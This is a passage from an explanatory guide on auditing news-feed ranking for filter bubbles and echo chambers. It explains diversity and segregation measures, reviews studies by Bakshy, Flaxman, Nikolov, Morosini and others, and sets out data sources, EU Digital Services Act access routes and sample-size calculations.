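If a new ranking moved Nora from the second row to the first, her feed would be wider by entropy and slightly narrower by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which depends more on the largest outlet. Such differences also appear in *Understanding the Information Cocoon* (Wang, Huang and Sang, 2025), which tested news recommenders on data from Microsoft News. Two of the recommenders averaged almost the same number of topics in a list of 20 articles, 4.56 and 4.67, but their entropies were 1.25 and 1.64.

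None of these formulas accounts for how different the outlets are. Four local papers carrying the same football report score the same as four papers covering different subjects, and four left-wing sites score the same as two left-wing and two right-wing sites.

Some researchers rescale entropy to run from 0 to 1 by dividing it by log₂ *n*, its largest possible value for *n* categories. *Does Offline Political Segregation Affect the Filter Bubble* (2014), a study of Dutch and Turkish Twitter users, gives the example of a user who receives 20 tweets from each political category but retweets only one category, so her incoming diversity is 1 and her outgoing diversity is 0. For outlets, the result depends heavily on *n*. The 7-1-1-1 feed scores 0.68 if *n* is the four outlets that appeared and 0.20 if *n* is a hundred outlets that could have appeared. If *n* counts only the outlets that appeared,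 the 5-5 feed scores 1 even though it contains only two outlets.

Entropy also rises with the number of links. If Nora's pool of 200 links comes from 100 outlets, two from each, its effective number is 100, but 30 links cannot come from more than 30 outlets. A random draw of 30 has an effective number of about 27, so a ranking that only shuffled the pool would seem to remove nearly three quarters of its variety. Comparing Nora's 30 links with many random sets of 30 from the same pool corrects for this.

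### The segregation index

Two groups can have equally varied feeds and still read entirely different things. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2011), in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, measured this with an index from research on racial segregation. For each outlet, they took the conservative share of its visits, leaving out people in the middle. They then averaged that share over the outlets conservatives visited, did the same for liberals, and subtracted the second average from the first:

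*S* = Σⱼ (*C*ⱼ/*C*) × *C*ⱼ/(*C*ⱼ + *L*ⱼ) − Σⱼ (*L*ⱼ/*L*) × *C*ⱼ/(*C*ⱼ + *L*ⱼ)

*C*ⱼ and *L*ⱼ are conservatives' and liberals' visits to outlet *j*, and *C* and *L* are their total visits. Suppose each side makes ten visits across two sites. Conservatives go to the first site eight times and the second twice, and liberals do the opposite. Conservatives' shares of the visits to the two sites are then 0.8 and 0.2. The average share across conservatives' visits is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the average across liberals' visits is 0.32. The index is the difference, 0.36. It would be 0 if both sides divided their visits the same way, and 1 if they had no site in common.

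### Counting by site or by article

The index depends on what counts as one item. Suppose one site publishes two articles, and ten conservatives read only the first while ten liberals read only the second.

- Counted by site, half the visits are conservative whoever the reader is, so the index is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.
- Counted by article, the first has only conservative readers and the second has none, so the index is 1 − 0 = 1.

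For the same set of visits, counting by article instead of by site can raise the index or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. The difference is likely to be largest for sites such as YouTube that carry material from both sides. This difference is central to a published dispute over Facebook's ranking, in which *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (Messing, 2023) argued for counting by article.

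Counting by article can err in the other direction when few people in the sample read each one. An article with one reader has a conservative share of either 0 or 1, so if every article had one reader, the index would be 1 even if people had picked their reading at random. Suppose each article has *k* readers, each equally likely to be conservative or liberal. A conservative counts toward the conservative share of whatever she reads, so her average exposure is (1 + (*k* − 1)/2)/*k*, while a liberal's is ((*k* − 1)/2)/*k*. The difference is 1/*k*, which is 0.5 for two readers and 0.01 for a hundred. An auditor with a small panel should leave each reader out of the share when calculating that reader's exposure, which makes the expected difference 0.

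The unit you count also affects entropy. Ten different articles from one newspaper have an effective number of 1 when counted by site and 10 when counted by article. If ten newspapers print the same agency report, the effective number is 10 by site and 1 by story.

### Overlap between users

The overlap between two users is the number of items both saw divided by the number that at least one of them saw. If two users each see ten links and four of those links are the same, the overlap is 4/16, or 25%. The next table shows overlap by outlet for four users who see four links each.

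| What the four users see | Effective number of outlets for each user | Overlap between any two users | Effective number of outlets for all 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same four outlets, one link from each | 4 | 100% | 4 |
| One outlet each, different for every user | 1 | 0% | 4 |
| Four outlets each, with none in common | 4 | 0% | 16 |
| The same single outlet | 1 | 100% | 1 |

In the first row, every feed is varied but identical to the others, while in the second, every feed is narrow and no two are alike. The last column is 4 in both rows, so data that pool everyone's links cannot distinguish the two cases. An auditor worried that Nora sees too little needs the first column, and one worried that citizens no longer read the same news needs the second.

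An overlap figure also needs a comparison. If Nora and a colleague had the same pool of 200 links and each saw a random 30, they would have an average of 4.5 links in common, or about 8% of all the links either of them saw. An overlap of 25% would mean the ranking had made their feeds more alike.

### What differs besides the ranking

Gentzkow and Shapiro's results show how much a verdict can depend on the comparison. In their data, the average liberal's news sites had an audience that was 53.1% conservative, and the index for online news was 7.5 percentage points, or 0.075. That is higher than for broadcast television (1.8), cable television (3.3) and local newspapers (4.8), but lower than for national newspapers (10.4). Online news was also much less segregated than people's face-to-face contact with neighbours. *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online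 partisan segregation* (2025) links Twitter users to public voter files covering 180 million Americans, then compares each user's isolation among fellow partisans online with their isolation where they live.

The comparisons open to an auditor differ in how well they isolate the ranking.

| Compared with | What differs besides the ranking |
|---|---|
| Random links from the user's own pool | Nothing, if the number of links is the same |
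| A chronological feed from the same contacts | People who post often, or have just posted, get more places |
| Random links from the whole service | Whom the user is connected to |
| Pages found through search | What the user was looking for |
| Direct visits to news sites | The user's habits and favourite outlets |

People have actually used chronological feeds, and the amplification ratio, which compares how often a kind of content appears with and without ranking, uses one as its baseline. But chronological order is not neutral. If one of Nora's contacts posted 30 links in the last ten minutes, they would fill her screen, and almost any ranking would look varied by comparison. Random draws from the pool avoid this problem, but no service offers such a feed.

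Random links from the whole service are a much more demanding comparison. Nikolov and his colleagues, who used search as their comparison instead, point out that such completely unbiased exposure may not occur in reality. A feed can be far less varied than those random links and still be more varied than anything else the person reads.

### Social media compared with search

*Measuring online social bubbles* (Nikolov, Oliveira and colleagues, 2015) used records of web traffic leaving Indiana University between October 2006 and May 2010. The anonymous records covered more than 100,000 people. The researchers sorted clicks by whether they came from a search engine, a social media site or web e-mail. After filtering, they had 106 million clicks to almost 7.2 million websites, including nearly 3,500 news sites.

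Search produced far more traffic than social media, so each month the researchers took equal samples from both, with 50,000 clicks from each for all websites and 1,000 from each for news sites. They then calculated the entropy of the websites people reached. It was significantly lower for social media than for search, both overall and for news, and the gap changed little over three and a half years. In two samples of 50 links that they chose as typical, one week of search traffic had an entropy of 5.4 bits and one week of social media traffic had 4.2, equivalent to about 42 and 18 equally common websites.

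These are pooled figures, so they could describe either of the first two rows in the table of four users. To study individuals, Nikolov and colleagues used AOL search logs and links posted on Twitter, both of which identified users. On days when the group's links were more varied, the average user's links were more varied too, with a correlation of 0.8 in each data set. This makes the pooled figures less likely to be misleading, but it doesn't show that the same person sees less variety on social media than through search. The AOL and Twitter users were different people, recorded seven years apart, and the Twitter data recorded what people posted rather than what they read.

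Search is also an odd comparison for a feed. Nora searches for a bus timetable, a drug dose and a plumber, which are on three different websites and which her friends have no reason to post. Part of the gap may therefore come from what people use search for, rather than from social media hiding anything. The social media category also included Reddit and YouTube, where much of the material does not come from a person's contacts. The choice of service may matter less for news, where people use search and social media in more similar ways. In a follow-up, *Quantifying Biases in Online Information Exposure* (2018), Nikolov and colleagues again found that search led to more diverse sources than social media, but the differences between services were smaller for news sites.

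### Social media and search compared with direct visits

Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, compared both with going straight to a news site. They used browsing records from March to May 2013 that users of a Microsoft browser toolbar had agreed to share. They narrowed the sample from 1.2 million Americans to the roughly 50,000 who had read at least ten serious news articles and two opinion pieces.

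They scored each of 100 news sites by the proportion of its readers who had voted Republican, estimated from how the site's popularity varied between counties. The BBC scored 0.30, ABC News 0.48 and Fox News 0.59. A reader's score was the typical score of the sites that reader visited. They defined segregation as the typical distance between the scores of two readers picked at random, calculated as √2 times the standard deviation of readers' scores. This differs from Gentzkow and Shapiro's index, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

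| How readers reached the article | Distance for news reports | Distance for opinion pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Google News | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Direct visit | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Social media or web e-mail | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Search | 0.12 | 0.20 |

By this measure, social media and search are slightly worse than direct visits for news reports and clearly worse for opinion. But when Flaxman and colleagues measured how much the scores varied within each person's reading, they found more variation through social media and search than through direct visits. Social media and search also brought people more articles from the opposite political side, although these were always less than 20% of the partisan articles.

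Two people's reading can move further apart even as each person's reading becomes more varied. When they go directly to news sites, Omar reads only an outlet that scores 0.45 and Priya only one that scores 0.50, so the distance between them is 0.05. On social media, Omar's articles come equally from outlets scoring 0.35 and 0.50, and Priya's from outlets scoring 0.45 and 0.60. Their averages are now 0.425 and 0.525, so the distance has doubled, but each of them reads a wider range than before.

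A service can easily show more variety than people get by visiting news sites directly, because most people have a favourite outlet. In this sample, 78% of readers got most of their news from a single publication. A service could do so and still show users much less variety than their contacts had shared.

The study recorded clicks, not what appeared on the screen, and it could not separate the effects of ranking, contacts and readers' own choices. Social media accounted for only 6% of news reading and 10% of opinion reading, compared with 79% and 67% for direct visits. An auditor in 2026 should treat those proportions as out of date, but the conflict between the two measures does not depend on them.

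### Links received compared with links posted

An audit can also compare what reaches people with what they say themselves. In *Network structure and patterns of information diversity on Twitter*, Shore, Baek and Dellarocas (2016) analysed nearly every tweet that linked to one of 119 news sites over 300 hours in September 2009. Their data covered 215,174 accounts and 908,565 tweets. Each site had a slant score from Gentzkow and Shapiro, negative for liberal and positive for conservative. For each account, they calculated the average slant of the links it posted and the average slant of the links posted by the accounts it followed.

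The researchers reasoned that in an echo chamber, the average slant of what an account posts would equal the average slant of what it receives, so a line predicting posted slant from received slant would have a slope of 1. The actual slope was between 0.67 and 0.72. If an account's feed averaged −0.5, its posts would average about −0.42, a little nearer the centre. A smaller check with data from 2017 gave slopes of 0.59 and 0.75.

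The average does not show how much accounts with similar feeds differed in what they posted. Nearly 93,000 accounts had feeds averaging between −0.75 and −0.25. Of these, 47% posted links in the same range, 16% posted more liberal links, and 37% posted less liberal links, including 7% whose links were clearly conservative (above 0.25). The median account posted only one link, so many accounts' scores reflect a single article.

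The slope also rose with prominence. Among the 1,956 accounts in the top 5% for both followers and news posting, it reached 1.17, so these accounts tended to post more extreme links than they received. They made up under 1% of the accounts, but Shore and colleagues found that the small core of popular, active accounts produced most of the tweets people received. An auditor therefore has to decide whether to describe the average account or the average tweet in a feed, because the two give different impressions of the same network.

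For an audit of ranking, the larger problem is that this design doesn't compare the feed with an alternative. Someone who receives only liberal links but posts moderate ones does not count as being in an echo chamber. The study also measured what followed accounts posted, not which of those posts appeared on the screen. It is better evidence of whether people repeat what their contacts say than of whether a feed is narrow.

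### How definitions and methods go with conclusions

Disagreements like these are common across the field. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 129 peer-reviewed studies published through 2023. It classed 76 as supporting the existence of echo chambers, 27 as mixed, and 26 as giving little or no support.

The conclusions tended to vary with the method. Studies that defined an echo chamber as a cluster of similar people, and looked for clusters in social network data, usually found one. Studies that measured what content people came across, especially surveys that also covered television and newspapers, usually found little sign of one. Both findings can be true of the same person. Nora might repost only articles from her own side, which would place her in a cluster, but also watch a television channel that people on both sides watch.

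Even within one method, the result can depend on how a connection is defined. A study of Catalan parliamentarians on Twitter found separate camps in the network of relations between them but not in the network of retweets. Hartmann and colleagues also warn of circular reasoning. If researchers infer people's politics from whom they follow, a finding that people follow others with the same politics largely repeats the researchers' own assumption.

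The 76 to 26 majority doesn't measure how likely echo chambers are. Of the 129 studies, 85 used the kind of network data that tends to show them, and many examined elections or groups already known for their strong views, such as opponents of vaccination. Method may not be the only reason the conclusions differ, since researchers using different methods also studied different platforms, countries and people. In surveys, people may exaggerate how varied their reading is. The review is least clear on the ten experiments, which it describes in one place as mostly finding echo chambers and in another as giving mixed or less conclusive results.

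### What to decide before looking at the data

An auditor who tries four measures, two units and four comparisons has 32 results to choose from. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an average of 1.6 will suggest a problem even if the ranking has no effect. A company with the same 32 results could publish the most flattering one. The auditor should therefore write down in advance the attribute (such as political side, topic or outlet), the unit, the comparison, and the size of change that counts as a failure.

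Statistical significance is not enough to set the limit, because with millions of users even a trivial difference will be significant. The limit has to be based on how much narrowing matters, and it should be defined as either an absolute or a relative change. For example, Flaxman and colleagues' figures for opinion pieces rise from 0.13 for direct visits to 0.17 for social media, an absolute increase of 0.04 and a relative increase of about 30%.

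For Nora's service, the auditor might choose political side as the attribute and the article as the unit. The auditor would measure the cross-cutting share of the political articles on each user's screen and compare it with the share in random sets of the same number of political articles from that user's pool. The ranking would fail if it lowered the share by more than five percentage points. With eight political articles on a screen, that is two fewer cross-cutting articles in every five screens.

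One screen of eight articles is far too small a sample to test this. If the true share is 25%, chance alone makes the share on one screen vary by about 15 points either way. Reducing that to one point takes about 1,900 articles, or some 235 screens, and more if the same articles keep appearing. An average over all users can also hide a failure, since it would stay the same if the ranking raised the share by ten points for half of them and lowered it by ten for the other half. The auditor could add a second limit, for example that no more than one user in twenty may lose over ten points, if there are enough screens from each user to measure it.

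## Collecting the data from platforms, volunteers and test accounts

To test Nora's service, an auditor needs a record of whom she is connected to, the 200 links in her candidate pool, and the 30 links that reached her screen, including each one's position there. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's page of popular posts, rotating the same ten posts through different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place reduced a participant's odds of choosing to read it by about 40%. If a ranking moved every cross-cutting link on Nora's screen to the bottom, their share of the 30 links would stay the same, but she would probably open fewer of them.

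The company may hold all three records. Everyone else has to work with less.

| Source | Whose feed it shows | Candidate pool | Common fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform logs | All users | Yes, if the company kept it | Items the service sent may never have reached the screen |
| Feeds donated by volunteers | People who agreed to take part | Usually missing | Volunteers differ from other users, and browser tools miss phone apps |
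| Scripted test accounts | Invented users | Partly, because the auditor picks the contacts | Behaviour is too simple to trigger normal personalisation |
| AI agents | Invented users whom a language model plays | Partly, for the same reason | The model's habits shape the feed |
| Requests under EU law | Users of very large services | Possibly | Slow, with frequent refusals |

### Platform logs

Only the company can see which links its system considered and left out, so its logs are the best source for comparing the links the system showed a person with all the links it considered. Outsiders usually can't check these logs, and the company may not have recorded what people actually saw.

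*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) shows how much an audit's conclusion can depend on which log it uses. Park analysed six months of records from a mobile news app, with 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks. The audit distinguished between the interests users had declared (preference), the articles the app listed for them (exposure) and the articles they opened (consumption).

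Users' declared interests predicted what they read only somewhat better than another user's interests did. For 77% of users, the category they clicked most was among their declared interests. When Park shuffled the declared interests between users, the figure was still 62%, because many people choose the same popular categories and click on them.

Few of the clicks came from the recommendation lists. Park could compare 11,440 clicks with a list the app had made for that user on the same day, and 11.3% were on an article in the list. If the app had assigned that day's recommended articles to users at random, the figure would have been 9.1%. Most clicks came through other parts of the app, including 65% through headline sections. An auditor who had only the recommendation log would not have seen how people reached most of the articles they clicked.

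Even those 11.3% of clicks may not have come from the lists. The log records that the app generated a list, but not whether the user scrolled through it or whether the click came before or after. It therefore measures what the app made available rather than what users saw.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the average user's recommendations had an entropy across news categories 0.288 higher than the user's clicks did, partly because users had many more recommendations than clicks. When Park compared the clicks with random sets of the same number of recommendations, the gap was 0.032 among users with at least five clicks and close to zero among those with at least ten.

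The 251 users with the fullest records still concentrated their clicks in fewer categories than the app recommended. Their Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration, was 0.082 higher for clicks than for equal-sized sets of recommendations. Park had no labels for political side, so could not test whether people avoided opposing views.

### Feeds donated by volunteers

A browser extension can record what appears on a volunteer's screen, in order and without the company's help. Volunteers have real contacts and years of past behaviour, which no test account can match. But people willing to install tracking software may differ from other users, and an extension cannot record what they read in a phone app. It also collects posts by the volunteers' friends, who never agreed to take part, so in Europe the auditor must also comply with data protection law.

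An extension can change a feed as well as record it. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025), 1,256 Americans used an extension that reordered their For You feed, the ranked feed on X, during the 2024 election campaign. The extension sent posts to a server before they appeared. There, a language model identified political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the server moved them up or down. This took about three seconds when a user first opened the feed. After a week, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party than a control group did, on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder.

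An auditor could use the same method to test a ranking rule. For example, half the volunteers could see links ordered by the number of contacts who shared them, while the other half see links in random order. But the extension could only rearrange links the service had already sent. Piccardi and colleagues ran into this limit when they wanted to show some people more hostile posts. They couldn't access every post on X, so they took the extra posts from other participants' feeds.

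Their sample also shows how selective such studies can be. At least 5% of a participant's feed had to be political or social content, and the researchers asked participants to use X only in a web browser. About a quarter of the 1,662 people who qualified and completed the first survey did not finish.

### Scripted test accounts

Researchers can avoid recruiting volunteers by opening their own accounts, often called sock puppets, and having a program scroll through the feed and record it. They choose the contacts, so they can recreate the ten-contact user from the earlier example, with eight accounts on one political side and two on the other. If the service also offers a complete chronological feed, the program can scroll to the end of it to collect the posts from accounts the user follows, which make up the in-network part of the candidate pool.

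The drawback of test accounts is that they don't behave like real users. In some audits they follow a chosen set of accounts and then do nothing, while in others they like or watch things according to a fixed script. If Nora's service promotes the contacts she interacts with most, a passive copy of her account would not show that effect, because it never interacts with anyone.

Test accounts also mostly follow public figures and news outlets, since strangers can follow those without approval. Nora's colleagues and relatives would not accept a friend request from a test account, so this method works better for services where people follow public accounts than for those where they connect with friends.

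### AI agents as test accounts

A language model can make a test account's behaviour less mechanical. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to run accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, during and just after the US presidential election.

1. They wrote 14 personas, drawing each one's age, gender, location, race and education from census data and its political type from a survey by the Pew Research Center.
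2. They planned 80 accounts for each persona, or 1,120 in all. Some failed X's verification when the team created them, which left 826.
3. Before the test began, the model looked at the accounts X suggested and chose which ones to follow, according to its persona.
4. Each account had eight sessions a day of about ten minutes, four on For You and four on Following, X's chronological feed.
5. For every post, the model chose to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The instructions told the model to do something other than ignore at least once in every five posts.

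Some copies of each persona gave X a different age, gender or location, while the model's instructions stayed the same. Any systematic difference between copies would come from how X treated those details. The changes had little effect on average across all personas, but 26 of 252 comparisons for individual personas were statistically significant, about twice the 13 expected by chance. An auditor of social link ranking could vary the contacts in the same way, by having copies of one persona follow the same accounts except for two.

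To compare the feeds, Morosini and colleagues calculated an amplification ratio for each kind of content:

*A* = (*R*/*C* − 1) × 100%

*R* is the content's share of posts in the ranked feed, and *C* is its share in the chronological feed. Daily shares were averaged within each account and then across accounts, so that accounts active for more days did not get more weight. A result of 0% means the content was equally common in both feeds.

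In the results below, brackets mark differences that could be due to chance.

| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | Amplification, all agents | Left-leaning agents | Right-leaning agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | (−6.1%) | (−1.4%) | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | (−4.0%) |
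| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| From authors with many followers | 64.5% | (+3.4%) | −11.0% | +38.4% |

A high amplification ratio can mean only a small change in a category's share of posts. Toxic posts had the highest amplification, but their share rose only from 3.9% to about 5.4%. The share of political posts rose from 38% to about 43%, the largest change in percentage points.

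The results look like narrowing for right-leaning agents, who got more posts from their own side and fewer from the other. Left-leaning agents got more posts from the other side and about as many from their own, so their cross-cutting share rose. It is less clear whether their feeds became more balanced, because right-leaning posts were already more than twice as common as left-leaning ones in the Following feeds overall.

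Morosini and colleagues caution that none of this isolates the effect of ranking. For You, unlike Following, includes posts from accounts the user does not follow. The feeds therefore differ in the pool of posts they draw from as well as in order, and the ratio measures the whole effect of switching from one to the other.

The pool of posts that a feed draws from can produce a large amplification ratio by itself. Suppose 20% of posts from followed accounts are political, and 40% of posts from other accounts are. A For You feed that drew half its posts at random from each group would be 30% political. Its amplification ratio would be +50%, even though the selection did not favor political posts. An auditor should at least record whether each post came from a followed account and report those posts separately.

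The chronological baseline is also limited because X's suggestions determined which accounts the agents could choose to follow at the start, and the agents followed only 13 more in 243,259 recorded actions. Their contacts were therefore a selection from X's recommendations and included no friends, relatives or colleagues. The study compares two feeds that X offers, but provides little evidence about how ranking treats the contacts people build up over years.

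The agents also limit what the study can show. The 826 accounts were copies of 14 personas, only six of them right-leaning, so the last column of the table depends on one model's simulation of six personas. All the accounts were new, and the study ran in the weeks around an election, which are unusual. On the first day, For You appeared to reduce left-leaning posts by 22%, but over the first week the reduction was 6% and no longer statistically significant. An audit that stopped after a day would have misjudged the feed people settle into.

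Running test accounts carries legal risk because it can break a platform's terms of service. Morosini and colleagues cited a 2018 American court decision on this kind of research and consulted a law clinic.

### Identical posts in the same Bluesky feed

According to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), Bluesky lets anyone collect data through its open programming interface, while TikTok requires researchers to apply and X charges for data except in certain cases under EU law. On Bluesky, an auditor can look up whom a user follows and what those accounts posted, and so reconstruct much of the pool of links that a link reader such as Sill ranks for that user.

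Bluesky also lets users publish their own ranking algorithms, called custom feeds, that others can subscribe to. Wang and Singhal (2026), in *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, requested the top 50 posts from 1,366 of these feeds about every ten minutes between February and April 2026. They looked for posts with identical text by different authors, published within two hours of each other, that could have appeared in the same list. Most were news or sports headlines, fan hashtags and greetings. Comparing them within one list holds the text, the feed and the moment constant, which is otherwise difficult to do without posting test material.

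The researchers found 64,853 matched sets across 250 feeds. In 33% of the sets, one copy made the top 50 while another did not appear. Much of the difference was associated with the author's history on the feed. When a copy by an author the feed had never listed during the study competed with one by an author it had listed before, the newcomer's copy ranked higher only 16% of the time. Even when newcomers had more followers, they lost 74% of the comparisons.

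Wang and Singhal scored a post's exposure as one divided by its rank, or zero if the feed did not list it. For an author, being new to the feed was associated with a score 0.061 lower, about the score of a post in 16th place. They did not randomly assign which authors had appeared in the feed before, and most of the feeds' algorithms are secret, so those authors may differ in some other way that leads the algorithms to rank their posts higher. Authors who seemed new may also have appeared before the study began.

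Like the simulation of popularity ranking, this design measures how visibility is divided among authors, not how varied each reader's feed is. Favoring familiar authors would reduce variety only if the newcomers also posted different things, and the study was designed so that they did not. An auditor could adapt the design for social link ranking by finding a reader's close friend and weak tie who shared the same article at about the same time, and checking whose post the service showed.

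### Access under the EU Digital Services Act

Three articles of the European Union's Digital Services Act can help auditors. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria their recommender systems use and any options for changing them. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, which is the automated processing of personal data to assess or predict things about a person. Article 40 gives researchers access to data.

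An auditor can use the first two without applying to anyone. The explanations under Article 27 help the auditor form a hypothesis about the ranking rule but, like published source code, they do not show what users were shown. The option under Article 38 gives the auditor a second feed for the same user. That feed need not be chronological or use the same candidate pool as the main feed, so comparing the two can raise the same difficulty as comparing For You with Following.

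Article 40 covers only services that the European Commission has designated as very large, with more than 45 million users in the EU, so it excludes small services such as Sill. The Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

Researchers have been able to request public data under Article 40(12) since 2023. They apply to the platform itself, and their chances depend heavily on which one. Bruns describes a tracker, based on researchers' own reports, that shows X rejecting about three quarters of applications and TikTok approving about three quarters. According to Tech Policy Press, the Commission's decision against X found that its access charges unlawfully restricted research and that platforms may not refuse public data to researchers merely because they have no institution or live outside the EU. Executive Digest's *Plataforma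 X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's compliance plan in July 2026 and gave the company six months to carry it out.

Candidate pools and ranking scores are not public, so an auditor who wants them has to request them under Article 40(4). This route opened later, with detailed rules dating from July 2025 and an application portal from October 2025 (*Puppets or partners?*, 2026). Researchers apply through national regulators, and the Irish regulator decides most cases because most large platforms have their European base in Ireland. The European Commission counted 49 applications by 19 May 2026. In mid-September, the social scientist Katrin Weller told a conference that regulators had not yet approved any (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*).

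The conditions explain part of the delay. Applicants must belong to a research institution, study a "systemic risk" to the EU, show that they cannot get the data elsewhere, meet security standards and apply separately for each platform. To help others prepare, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) described their own rejected request in *If at first you don't succeed*. Applicants must also specify data they have never seen. Platforms publish catalogues to help with this, but Weller called them superficial. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a circular funding problem, in which researchers need data to win funding but need funding to get through the application for data.

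An auditor starting now should apply for platform data if the question requires the pool of links the ranking chose from and only the company holds it, but should plan a study that can go ahead without that data.

### How many users an audit needs

Suppose 24% of the political links in one version of a feed are cross-cutting, and a new ranking lowers this to 22.5%. An auditor randomly assigns users to the two versions and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. For independent exposures, the number needed in each group is

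*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With these numbers, *n* is about 12,400.

But links in the same person's feed are not independent. If most of Nora's contacts lean one way, her 50th link adds little to what the first 49 showed about the service. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of links per user and ρ is the correlation between links seen by the same user. With 50 links per user and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the auditor needs about 134,000 exposures in each group, or about 2,700 users.

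Collecting more from each person barely helps. With 500 links per user instead of 50, each group would still need about 2,500 users.

With only 200 users in each group and 50 links from each user, the audit would have about a 12% chance of detecting the true fall of 1.5 percentage points. The auditor would therefore probably report "no significant difference" even though the ranking had narrowed people's feeds. The margin of error would be nearly four points either way, so a measured difference of zero would be compatible with a fall more than twice the real one. If the audit did find a significant fall, it would overstate the size, because an estimate would have to be nearly four points to count as significant. The auditor should report the margin of error along with the verdict.

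The auditor needs far fewer users if each one is shown both feeds. Nora's contacts affect both of her feeds, so much of her difference from other users cancels out when the auditor subtracts one feed's share from the other's. If the ranking changed everyone's share by the same amount, about 200 users with 50 links from each feed would be enough, compared with 5,400 in two separate groups. In practice the ranking will affect some people more than others, so the auditor will need more than 200. If users' underlying shares in the two feeds had a correlation of 0.8, the auditor would need about 700.

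Morosini and colleagues used this paired design, with each agent browsing both feeds. What a user does in one feed could change what the other shows, so they checked whether the feeds grew more alike over time. They found that the differences stabilised after the first week. An auditor working with volunteers can also randomise which feed each person sees first. Before choosing the final sample size, the auditor can run a pilot with a few dozen people and replace the assumed correlations with rough estimates.

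## Separating the effects of contacts, ranking and clicks

An auditor who has the records can compare the mix of links at the four stages described earlier: everything shared, shared by contacts, shown and clicked. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, who all worked for Facebook, did this with the company's own logs in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015).

The data covered 10.1 million active American users who stated their politics on their profiles, over six months from July 2014. American users shared 7 million different links in that time. Software used the articles' wording to class about 13% of the links as hard news, such as politics and world affairs, rather than sport or entertainment. The researchers kept the 226,000 hard-news links that at least 20 people with stated politics had shared. Friends' posts gave the users about 3.8 billion chances to see one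 of these links. In 903 million cases the link appeared on the screen, and users clicked 59 million times.

### Scoring a link by who shared it

To decide which links were cross-cutting, Bakshy and colleagues scored each article by the average politics of the people who shared it, ignoring its content. In their example, three liberals (−1 each), one moderate (0) and one conservative (+1) share an article. Its score is (−3 + 0 + 1)/5 = −0.4, so it leans liberal. Across whole websites, the average score was +0.80 for Fox News and −0.65 for the Huffington Post.

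This method can score hundreds of thousands of articles without anyone reading them, but it measures an article's audience rather than its argument. Eli Pariser, whose book introduced the term "filter bubble", gave an example in a response that Gizmodo republished. If conservatives liked unicorns, a news story about unicorns would count as conservative. Similarly, an article that liberals shared to mock it would count as liberal.

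### Working through the stages

If users had received hard news from random people on Facebook, 45% of it would have been cross-cutting for liberals and 40% for conservatives. Among the links their friends shared, the figures were 24% and 35%.

For the two later stages, Bakshy and colleagues reported how much less likely a cross-cutting link was to get through than a like-minded one. Let *p* be the cross-cutting share before a stage. Let *r* be the chance that a cross-cutting link gets through, divided by the chance that a like-minded link does. The share afterwards is

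*p*′ = *rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*)

For liberals, a cross-cutting link from a friend was 8% less likely to reach the screen, so *r* is 0.92. Out of every 100 links from friends, the 24 cross-cutting ones fall to 24 × 0.92 = 22.1, while the other 76 remain. The cross-cutting share is then 22.1/98.1, or 22.5%. Liberals were also 6% less likely to click on a cross-cutting link that they saw, which lowers the share to about 21.5%. For conservatives, the reductions were 5% from ranking and 17% from clicking.

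The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate a relative likelihood from a change in percentages. A drop from 45% to 24% means a cross-cutting link was 61% less likely than a like-minded one to come from a liberal's friends, compared with random sharing. The effect of friends can then be compared directly with the effects of ranking and clicks.

| Stage | Liberals: cross-cutting share | Liberals: reduction at this stage | Conservatives: cross-cutting share | Conservatives: reduction at this stage |
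|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random links | 45% | – | 40% | – |
| Friends' links | 24% | 61% | 35% | 19% |
| On the screen | 22.5% | 8% | 33.8% | 5% |
| Clicked | 21.5% | 6% | 29.8% | 17% |

Among liberals, friends account for 21 of the 23.5 percentage points of narrowing. Among conservatives, friends account for 5 points, clicks for 4, and ranking for a little over 1. An auditor who pooled the two groups would miss this difference.

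The calculation treats every link that isn't cross-cutting as like-minded, but the study also had a neutral class. Since 45% and 40% add up to 85%, about 15% of the random links were probably neutral. If neutral links got through at a rate between those of the other two kinds, the shares on the screen and among clicks would change by about a point at most, but the reductions at the friends stage would be larger than the table shows, up to about 69% for liberals and 24% for conservatives.

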